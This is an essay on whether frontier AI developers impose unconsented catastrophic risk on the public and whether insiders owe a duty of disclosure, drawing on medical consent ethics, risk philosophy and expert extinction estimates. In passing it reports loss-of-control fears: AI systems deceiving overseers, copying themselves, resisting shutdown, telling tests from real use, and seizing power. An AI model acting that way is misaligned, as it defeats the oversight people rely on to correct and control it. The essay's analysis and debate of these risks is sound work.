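# Informed consent to imposed risk and the public's right to know about AI dangers

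## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party creates for others who did not choose it. Motorists impose risks on pedestrians, and chemical plants impose them on nearby towns. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also impose a risk, and some of the people who run or work for them believe the technology could kill everyone. Ethics and law offer two older ideas for judging such conduct. Informed consent comes from medicine, and the right to know is a claim to information about hazards that other people create for you.

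In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares releasing advanced AI to a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Altman was also weighing a hoped-for benefit against a far larger possible loss, but unlike the taxi driver, he did not ask the people at risk.

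Häggström names three differences between the cases and thinks that all of them make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. Two of them plainly do. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable probability for a new AI model, and Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake. The effect of scale is less clear. Eight billion lives are far more than the four in the car, but the good that a widely used model might do is also worth far more than five minutes, and each person still has their own chance of death to weigh against their own share of the benefit. Scale strengthens the duty only if losing everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, which many people believe.

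The passenger can also work out the 1% without help, because the bridge and the gap are in plain view. But if the engine had been cutting out all day, and only the driver and a mechanic in the front seat knew, passengers who said yes would be permitting a jump they would never have agreed to had they known about the engine. Even if the driver meant to jump whatever they answered, they would still want the mechanic to speak up so that they could protest or get out. The public is in roughly the same position as those passengers.

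### Frontier AI and the catastrophes at issue

The argument concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its staff train a model with enormous computing power, refine it, test it, and then use it in-house or release it to customers. Danger can arise before release because, as Häggström points out, testers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe to run.

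Catastrophic risk means a chance of mass death or of lasting loss of human control, up to and including extinction. California's legislators needed thresholds that a court could apply, and they set a lower one for catastrophic risk in SB 53, a state law of September 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*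 (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, gives the full text. Fifty deaths would be enough to raise the question of consent, but catastrophic risk in the wider sense raises it for everyone alive.

The legal list covers misuse and loss of control, the two routes to catastrophe that dominate the debate. In misuse, people use a capable model to carry out attacks they otherwise could not. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The fear about loss of control, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it, is that a system will deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down.

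Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems to the goals their makers intend, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These are personal judgments, and Axios adds that inside a lab a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Truthdig's opinion essay *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* overstates Amodei's estimate, presenting it as a 25% chance that the technology "might kill everyone". Some experts reject the extinction estimates altogether. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can by themselves become superintelligent and threaten human existence. He still objects to the companies' conduct, because he thinks AI can do great harm without being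 superintelligent.

An insider is a person who works or has worked at a frontier developer and knows things about its systems or plans that the public does not. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports a recent example. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a public post quoted in Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, the employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. That group probably excludes researchers who train models and many others who know a great deal.

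### Informed consent

Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who has received, and understood, the information that matters to the decision. Its modern form comes from a murder trial held at Nuremberg from December 1946 to July 1947, in which an American military tribunal tried 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts the defence's argument that the accused had followed common practice, which it supported by pointing to American researchers who had run malaria experiments on convicts. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who testified for the prosecution, conceded that no written principles for such research had existed anywhere before December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted some for the trial.

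The judges therefore set out ten principles of their own in August 1947, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must be free of force, fraud and constraint, and must know and understand enough to decide, including "all inconveniences and hazards reasonably to be expected". Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment, from junior staff to whoever runs the laboratory, has a personal duty to ascertain the quality of the consent, and nobody may delegate that duty with impunity.

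No nation has adopted the whole Code as law, but it was widely influential. Governments wrote its consent requirement into Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966. In the United States, a national commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out the ethics of research and divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* explains that the commission would accept incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needed it, subjects later learned the truth where appropriate, and the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal. Ordinary medicine changed as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts the present rule with a line from the Hippocratic tradition, "Conceal most things from the patient", and dates the new doctrine's rise to the twentieth century.

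Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements: disclosure of information, understanding of that information, voluntariness (nobody else controls the choice), competence to make the choice, and the consent itself, which many writers now call authorization. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept this list as a summary of the rules that hospitals and courts apply, but not as a definition of consent. A physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without any disclosure, because she already understands the procedure. But informed consent always requires authorization, in which a person uses her own authority to give someone else the right to act and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not authorize it.

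Faden and Beauchamp separate this sense of consent from a second one, in which consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Their example is Carol, who is nineteen and agrees, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her injured twin. The age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one, so she has given informed consent in the moral sense but not in the institutional sense. A patient who signs a form without reading it is the opposite and more common case. Users of an AI product who click through its terms are probably closer to that patient than to Carol, and people who never use the product have not even accepted its terms. Green (2023) observes in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but a bystander hit by the car does not.

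If consent requires understanding, telling people about a risk is only a means to that, and an insider who publishes a technical report nobody can follow has done little for anyone's consent. Some philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that consent can be valid when the researcher explained the risks fairly but the subject failed to understand them. How much a duty to inform requires depends a good deal on which view is right.

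### The argument in five steps

The argument about AI combines the idea of imposed risk with this account of consent:

1. AI development imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Imposing such a risk needs consent, or a justification that can stand in for it.
3. Consent and its substitutes require accurate information, or else people have a claim to that information in its own right.
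4. Only insiders hold some of that information.
5. So insiders have a duty to disclose it.

A disclosure duty here is an obligation to pass on information about a danger to those entitled to it or to someone acting for them. The fifth line of the argument is its conclusion, and the other four support it.

The people whose conduct is in question would find the first premise hardest to deny. A company whose head of alignment science puts the odds of extinction above one in ten cannot easily tell the public that the risk is trivial. Someone who shares Newport's doubts can still accept the premise because of lesser harms, though the resulting duty may then be weaker.

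Premise 2 would forbid most of modern life without its second clause. Officials change traffic rules in ways that greatly affect accident rates, and almost nobody thinks they need each citizen's permission. One possible substitute for individual consent is collective authorization, in which a group approves a risk through a political procedure that binds even members who object. Despite the appeal of the taxi example, Häggström thinks the medical model of consent does not extend to a whole population, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban.

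Much of the argument depends on premise 3, which combines two separate ideas. The first is that any substitute for consent is only as good as the information it is based on. If a regulator approves the jump without hearing about the engine, that approval doesn't cover the jump the passengers will make. The second is that the passengers may have a claim to hear about the engine even if nobody is going to ask them anything. The second idea matters because it could hold even if the first fails. Someone who thinks eight billion people cannot consent to anything might still think they should know what is coming.

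Premise 4 is a factual claim, and it is only partly true of what insiders believe. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, as Häggström recalls. Yet Axios reported in September 2026 that millions of people had only just discovered that leading researchers put numbers on that risk. The beliefs had been public for three years without being widely known, which again shows that disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Insiders are more likely to be the only ones who know about test results, near misses and internal plans. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. But insiders may not know about every danger either. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real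 use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. In that case, the most important thing an insider can disclose may be how little the company knows about what its models can do.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. The duty to tell the passengers about the engine falls first on the driver. The mechanic has the same knowledge, but knowing something that someone else ought to disclose does not automatically create a duty to disclose it. The argument needs a further principle, perhaps that when the person who should speak stays silent, the duty passes to others who know and can speak without too great a sacrifice. The Nuremberg judges offer some support for this, since the duty they set out applied to everyone who engages in an experiment. An engineer at an AI company could reply that building a product is not experimenting on the public, but that reply would be stronger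 if the people in charge knew what the product would do.

### The claim about democracy

People who make this argument often also claim that the democratic legitimacy of AI development depends on the candor of insiders. Democratic legitimacy gives a political decision a claim to be accepted even by those who disagree with it. Candor means saying what one believes about a danger and how sure one is, without misleading omissions. On this view, voters and their representatives cannot properly approve a risk if the people who know most about it have given them a false picture or told them nothing.

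Häggström comes close to this when he calls for democratically legitimate collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed. He wrote of these conditions in 2025, "At present, we have none of this." The Truthdig essay is blunter and calls the companies' conduct tyranny because they build without the public's permission. It recalls that Altman spoke in 2016 of a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, and complains that OpenAI never created one. That complaint is about the lack of a vote, but the claim about candor would still apply if a vote took place, since an uninformed vote might authorize very little.

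The two lines of argument can also lead to different conclusions. The five-step argument concerns what each person exposed to the risk may demand, while the democratic claim concerns the legitimacy of a political community's collective decision. A Norwegian can't vote in the United States, where most of the leading companies are, and so has no share in any approval American voters might give. Under the five-step argument, that Norwegian still has the same claim to hear about the danger as someone in San Francisco.

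## When imposing a risk wrongs the people exposed

If the taxi driver ignores his passengers, jumps the gap and lands safely, he has hurt nobody, but most passengers would still feel wronged. Philosophers call this pure risk, meaning a chance of harm that never turns into harm. The risk of extinction from AI has also been pure risk so far, because no extinction has happened. If people can complain only of actual injuries, premise 2 has no force until the catastrophe happens, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to complain.

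### Whether exposure alone can wrong someone

Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, retells the usual test case, a game of Russian roulette from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks". Person A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of person B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never learns what happened. Smith thinks A has infringed B's rights, because no amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish A for it.

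It is harder to say what B has lost. Klaus Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) reviews the main answers. Stephen Perry holds that risks are not harms, because talk of risk only reflects our ignorance. If a toxin makes a quarter of the workers who breathe it ill, the reason may be that it acts on a trait only they have. The rest were never going to fall ill, so the 25% describes the group and not any one worker. Claire Finkelstein holds that a risk can itself be a harm. Steigleder agrees with her about some cases, such as an airline that lets a full plane take off with a defect that makes a crash more likely. John Oberdiek thinks a risk takes away freedom by closing off safe options, as a hidden trap does even for people who never notice it. Steigleder objects that roadworks close off options too, yet pedestrians have no grievance if the workmen fence the holes, and that people object to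 the trap because it is dangerous.

In Steigleder's own view, imposing a risk can be wrong even if risk is not itself a harm. He argues that if other people have a duty not to take your life, they also need a good reason to create a real possibility of taking it. He imagines two men who find a pistol on a table, neither knowing whether it is loaded. On a whim, one of them aims it at the other and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so there was never any danger. Steigleder still thinks the man acted wrongly, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded.

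Häggström recalls a real case much like this one. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a report in which its staff judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said these risks needed further research. If Steigleder is right, neither group can answer its critics just by pointing out that the feared disaster did not happen.

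### The paralysis problem

A right against all imposed risk would forbid nearly every action. Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, and driving carries a larger chance of killing a pedestrian. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm (2016) finds serious practical difficulties with two proposed solutions to this "Paralysis Problem", a risk threshold and compensation. He concludes that the problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can say what level of risk matters morally.

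With a threshold, people have a right only against risks above a certain level. Smith objects with another game of roulette. A chooses one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at B. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below a threshold of, say, one in 500,000, yet A plainly should not do it. A threshold also works badly when a risk is spread over many people, as Smith shows with a case from David McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those numbers, only the neighbour at the pond has a complaint, although the chance that someone on the river comes to harm is about 63%.

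Neither objection helps a frontier developer much when it faces a threshold. Nobody can spread the risk of extinction thinly, because everyone would die together. A 2% chance of extinction is a 2% chance of death for each person on Earth, which is 10,000 times the threshold in Smith's example. If the chance is above 10%, each of us faces worse odds than in Russian roulette with a ten-chamber revolver.

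McCarthy maintains that people have a right against every risk, however small, but denies that rights are absolute. A man who will die without a certain drug may take it from someone else's store if he has no time to ask. He permissibly infringes the owner's right. On this view, the person making toast also permissibly infringes a right. Smith replies that this makes rights very weak, if a wish for toast can outweigh one.

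People who infringe a right permissibly may still owe compensation for any harm that results. Compensation works well for property. In Steigleder's example, a woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and would buy a new copy after a spill. She may not if the book is an irreplaceable first edition, or if she could not afford to replace it. But money cannot make up for a death, and a court can at most compensate the survivors. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even a catastrophe that killed a million people would probably leave a debt beyond any company's means, so the company would be like the woman who could not afford to replace the book.

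A company could instead pay people in advance for being at risk. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that victims of risky practices have reason to want compensation for the harm they suffer, not merely for the risk of it. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so people could only be paid for the risk in advance.

Smith's own solution is to measure risk by how much special explanation a bad outcome would need. He calls this normic risk. B's death at roulette would need no special explanation, however many revolvers A had to choose from. If the neighbour died because A made toast, the explanation would have to include other things, such as bad wiring, a gas leak and some reason why A did not raise the alarm. Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and compares the most normal worlds in which A acts with the most normal worlds in which A acts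 and B is harmed. The smaller the gap, the higher the risk. On his account, people have a right that others not do things for which this gap is too small. This rules out roulette with any number of revolvers and permits toast. It also deals with the river, because if it would be normal for someone downstream to fall ill, it must be normal for some particular person to fall ill.

On this account, the dispute over AI risk is about whether a disaster would need special explanation, rather than how probable it is. Häggström thinks machines may become far better than humans at the skills needed to seize power, and may develop aims of their own unless someone prevents it. If he is right, a takeover by such a machine would need no special explanation, and building it would be like playing roulette, whatever the odds. Building it would be more like making toast if a disaster required a long chain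 of unrelated failures, which would need special explanation.

Smith's account handles repeated risks less well. It ranks a series of equally abnormal dangers as no riskier than one of them, so the hundredth release of a model would add no risk to the first. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have objected that risks add up. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) replies that a revised notion of maximal risk avoids their criticisms "to an extent". Smith also allows that people might have both a right against probable harm and a right against normal harm, and for AI the combination looks safer than either alone.

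Steigleder avoids paralysis by distinguishing between kinds of risk. Driving is generally permissible because a careful driver can control the danger to pedestrians. Risks that nobody can adequately control, or that could kill many people at once, are generally forbidden unless there is a sufficient reason to take them. Such a reason may be the informed consent of the people exposed, the protection of more important rights, or what he calls normative inevitability, where only a risky practice can prevent greater risks.

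A developer who has not asked anyone's permission would probably appeal to inevitability, perhaps by arguing that AI will cure diseases or avert other disasters. Steigleder accepts such an appeal only if the practice leaves each person's rights better protected than before and the community insures those who are actually harmed. Nobody can insure humanity against extinction, so Premise 2 holds up well under his theory, provided the danger is real enough to count.

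### Complaints, exchanges and expected deaths

Some philosophers reach similar conclusions without starting from rights. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit an act, but they disagree about how to apply this test to risk. Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) defends the ex ante version, which weighs each person's complaint before anyone knows the outcome and discounts it by the probability of harm. In the ex post version, whoever ends up harmed has a complaint at full strength. If a vaccine prevents a painful illness but kills one recipient in a million, the ex ante version weighs each recipient's tiny complaint against a larger benefit to that same person, while the ex post version weighs one person's death against the pain the others avoid.

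The ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism differ less when the risk is extinction, because no lucky majority would benefit at the expense of the unlucky. Even ex ante, people would have very different complaints. A dying patient might gladly accept a 2% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy child in a country that the benefits reach late, if at all, has much more to lose. Contractualists compare individual complaints rather than adding them up, so the child's complaint alone may be enough to make the project wrong.

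Sven Ove Hansson proposes that people may impose risks on one another if the exchange is fair. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and the risks roughly cancel. Steigleder doubts that anyone can check whether the totals match, and points out that pedestrians who never drive get no such exchange. With AI, we don't need to compare totals to see that the exchange is unequal, because a farmer in Kenya imposes no risk on a laboratory in San Francisco comparable to a chance of killing everyone there.

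Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes and usually measure a risk by the average harm to expect from it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists this as one of several technical meanings of "risk". Häggström gives an example: if releasing GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A consequentialist would still have to weigh those deaths against the benefits, and they would be outweighed if the model helped doctors save 10,000 lives.

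Häggström does not treat the calculation as decisive. It multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as Pascal's Wager does, and decision theorists still disagree about whether that makes sense. The result also depends heavily on which people are included. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people might live on Earth in the future, and including them brings the expected deaths from the same one-in-a-million risk to 10 billion.

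In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a more personal way of setting the limit. His "Faust parameter" is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 0.02. Häggström describes it more broadly, as the level of risk below which Aaronson would not halt AI development. When some readers took the 2% as an estimate of the danger, Aaronson replied that it was not, but that he would also give about a 2% chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it helps save humanity. He therefore favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". He was working on safety at OpenAI at the time.

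A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. Aaronson may be entitled to gamble his own life at those odds, but this gamble also risks everyone else's. Other people would accept different levels of risk. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which reports a survey of national-security practitioners. In the survey, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to keep the United States in the lead.

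Häggström warns about applying the parameter one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, the next Claude and the next Gemini. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98^n, which falls just below one half at the thirty-fifth release (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). At a risk of one in a million per release, it would take about 693,000 releases to reach the same point. This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If the main uncertainty is whether AI of this kind is dangerous at all, every safe release is some evidence that it is not, and the total risk is lower than the formula suggests. That evidence is less reassuring when each new model can do things the last one could not.

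### Current estimates and their critics

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is not unusual among people who work on AI safety. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for many years, gives no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

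Some of these figures refer only to extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Amodei's 10–25%, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it, is the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold. It counts a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the world has survived losses of that size before. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, and five of those more than 10% likely to do so even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

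Surveys of the wider field give lower numbers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The higher mean suggests that a minority gave very high answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined, and told Scientific American that many of the questions took the doomers' point of view for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Researchers may have grown more worried since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those in a new survey want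 to slow or stop frontier development.

Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that putting a figure like 10% on the risk of extinction gives the claim scientific authority, although no data support the figure. Hinton agrees that the data are lacking, and told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks that catastrophe from AI is much less likely than nuclear war.

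In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI now solves problems that generations of mathematicians could not, but he doubts that it can keep improving itself without human direction, as most extinction scenarios assume. Existing systems improve particular components toward goals that people set. He compares this with seventy years of attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, in which biologists have produced many of the parts but have never got them to sustain one another. He also asks what target a machine could have optimized in order to discover calculus or evolution. This is a serious objection to forecasts of a sudden intelligence explosion. It is weaker against other routes to disaster, because a machine could escape human control without inventing anything like calculus, and a person who wants to make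 a weapon needs only a competent assistant.

### If the sceptics are right

Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction is real but vanishingly small, perhaps the 10^-30 that Häggström says is hardly worth raising an eyebrow over. If people have a right against every risk, AI development still infringes it, but making toast does too, so the infringement means little. If the right covers only risks above some threshold of probability, the developers infringe nobody's rights. On Smith's normalcy account, the low probability alone doesn't excuse the developers, just as adding revolvers to lower the odds doesn't excuse Russian roulette. They would do no wrong only if extinction, like a fatal toaster fire, would need a good deal of special explanation. A contractualist would find only the faintest complaint, and Hansson would have almost no risk to weigh.

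Consequentialists have the most trouble here, because on some of Bostrom's larger estimates of future lives, even a 10^-30 chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. They could adopt a rule about de minimis risk, which Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defines as a risk so small that one may legitimately ignore it when making a decision. But attempts to fit that rule into decision theory have run into well-known difficulties, which Smith uses normic risk to avoid.

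Shendruk objects instead that there is no basis for a number, but this lack of evidence does much less to excuse the developers. The man in Steigleder's story had no figure for the chance that the pistol was loaded, and his ignorance was a reason to leave it alone. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a similar case from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. Häggström, who judges the current risk to be well into double digits, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before release.

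Researchers who believe in a danger that sceptics deny are also in an awkward position. Smith imagines a man who does not want toast and uses his toaster only to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. His motive is nasty, but the act is practically harmless, and the neighbour is not entitled to break his fingers to stop him. An engineer who feared AI and kept building it would be in much the same position if the danger were obviously imaginary, but it is not, since half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 5% or more. For Steigleder, it is enough that a reasonable person would have to take the danger seriously, even if the sceptics later turn out to have been right.

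Smaller catastrophes would still raise the problem with thresholds. Suppose a new model creates a 1% chance that someone uses it in an attack that kills 8,000 people. If everyone on Earth is equally likely to be a victim, each person's risk is one in 100 million, which is far below any plausible threshold and too small to ground much of an ex ante complaint. A consequentialist would weigh the 80 expected deaths against the model's benefits. Smith would ask whether such an attack is a normal result of releasing a model that can help with it. If it is, the developer has wronged people who would have no complaint under a threshold.

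## Whether a whole population can consent to a risk

Steigleder counts the informed consent of the people exposed among the reasons that can justify a dangerous practice. A surgeon can get that consent by explaining an operation to the patient and asking, but a frontier AI developer would need it from eight billion people, most of whom have never dealt with the company. Philosophers of technology have debated since the 1980s whether consent is possible on that scale.

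### Engineering as an experiment on the public

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. Engineers cannot foresee everything a new product will do once people use it, so releasing it is partly an experiment "performed on persons, not on inanimate objects" (quoted in Fisher and Lightner, *Entering the Social Experiment*, 2009). Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe the public the sort of advice a responsible physician gives about a drug's side effects, and must respect each person's right to decide whether to enter the experiment. Fisher and Lightner argue that engineers do not study society as physicians study the human body, so they may not know what to warn people about. They think engineers would do better to describe several possible futures than to predict one.

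*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. A new bridge of a familiar design does not qualify. After more than fifty years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is. A frontier AI model clearly qualifies, and releasing one is an experiment whatever its builder intends, because nobody knows how it will turn out.

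Martin and Schinzinger realised that engineers often cannot identify every subject, so they set two conditions for such cases. Someone must have spread the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand, and a group representing many subjects with similar interests and exposure must have consented on their behalf. Van de Poel finds problems with both conditions. Martin and Schinzinger do not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can block the project, and if it need not, the result looks more like a vote than informed consent. The necessary information may also not exist. Researchers in a clinical trial can usually list a drug's possible effects, even when they cannot say how likely each one is, but nobody may be able to do the same for a new technology.

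### Hansson's objections and a defence of group consent

Sven Ove Hansson, who advocates fair exchanges of risk, argued in 2006 that informed consent does not fit groups at all. He gave three reasons, some of which apply to AI more strongly than others.

One obstacle to a whole population's consent is that it can be impossible to say precisely who belongs to the affected group. This is a serious problem for an airport or a chemical plant, where the danger fades with distance. It matters much less for human extinction, because everyone alive is in the group. It matters again for smaller catastrophes, such as an attack in an unknown city that a model helps someone carry out.

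Hansson also objects that consent carries a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medicine is unusual in this respect, because one untrained patient can overrule any number of expert physicians. If a developer asked all eight billion of us and only one person in a million refused, it would face 8,000 vetoes. Some opponents of AI development would welcome that result, and a veto does seem less absurd for a project that might kill everyone than for a new railway. But people could also veto a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed treaty would give up useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though in its view less than the present course does. Somebody would refuse that risk too. A rule that forbids both the project and any enforceable ban on it gives a government no guidance.

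Hansson's most important reason is that people asked for consent can only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should help work out the alternatives. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) helps explain why this is seldom a problem in medicine. Patient and physician usually agree that the aim is health, so a yes or a no is often enough. The aims of technology are more open to dispute. When phone companies put up antennas for third-generation mobile phones, opponents complained that the existing network was good enough and that the new antennas were only for "addicted consumers". Asking them to accept the health risk of an antenna would not have addressed their objection that it was unnecessary.

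Much the same is true of AI. A person may want software that translates documents or predicts the shapes of proteins and still not want anyone to build a machine more capable than all of humanity. If a developer asked only whether it could release its next model, that person would have no way to express that view. Asveld also reports that some people would be less willing to give DNA samples to a medical collection if a company asked for them. Patients tend to trust physicians partly because they assume they both want the same thing, and people have less reason to assume that of a business racing its competitors. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to medicine, but should give each individual less power to decide.

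The philosopher Jukka Varelius defended group consent in 2009, mainly against the objection about vetoes. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate even in a group, but where it is not, each person's say should depend on how much they have at stake. Suppose a woman owns land that means nothing to her, and other people can survive only by using it. Varelius says it would be strange to give her a veto just because she owns the land.

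Applying this scheme to AI would greatly change who decides. Everyone has a life at stake, so a farmer in Kenya would have about as much say as an executive in San Francisco, whose share options would add little. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and Varelius admits that it is hard to define which effects on people should count. It would be difficult, for example, to compare the stakes of a dying patient who hopes for a cure with those of a healthy child who fears a catastrophe. People who lose under the scheme would also not have consented in the way a patient does. As in a vote, they would have had a fair share in a decision that went against them, which may be good enough.

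### Explicit consent

The closest comparison with AI is probably geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to inject sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. This would affect everyone on Earth and people not yet born, nobody could opt out, and its effects are very uncertain. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* describes three models of consent that people might have in mind when they say such a project needs consent. The models differ in what counts as consent and in who has to be informed.

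Explicit consent is the kind a patient gives, where each person actually agrees in advance. Wong notes that critics of geoengineering usually assume this model, often without saying so. Explicit consent requires the most information, because every person has to receive and understand it.

This approach also requires asking for consent very often. Wong points out that a legitimate institution can still make illegitimate decisions, so people would have to consent to each decision and not just to the institution. For AI, that would mean asking again for each frontier model, before the developer tests it, because testing can itself be dangerous.

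Future generations cannot take part in decisions made now. In the debate over heritable changes to human DNA, both sides have appealed to what future people consent to, or would consent to. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that this appeal is confused and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict the technology. If AI caused human extinction, the future people would never exist, so the case for protecting them has to rest on something other than consent, such as the value of the lives they would have led. After a lasting loss of human control, people would still be born, but into a condition that nobody could have asked them about.

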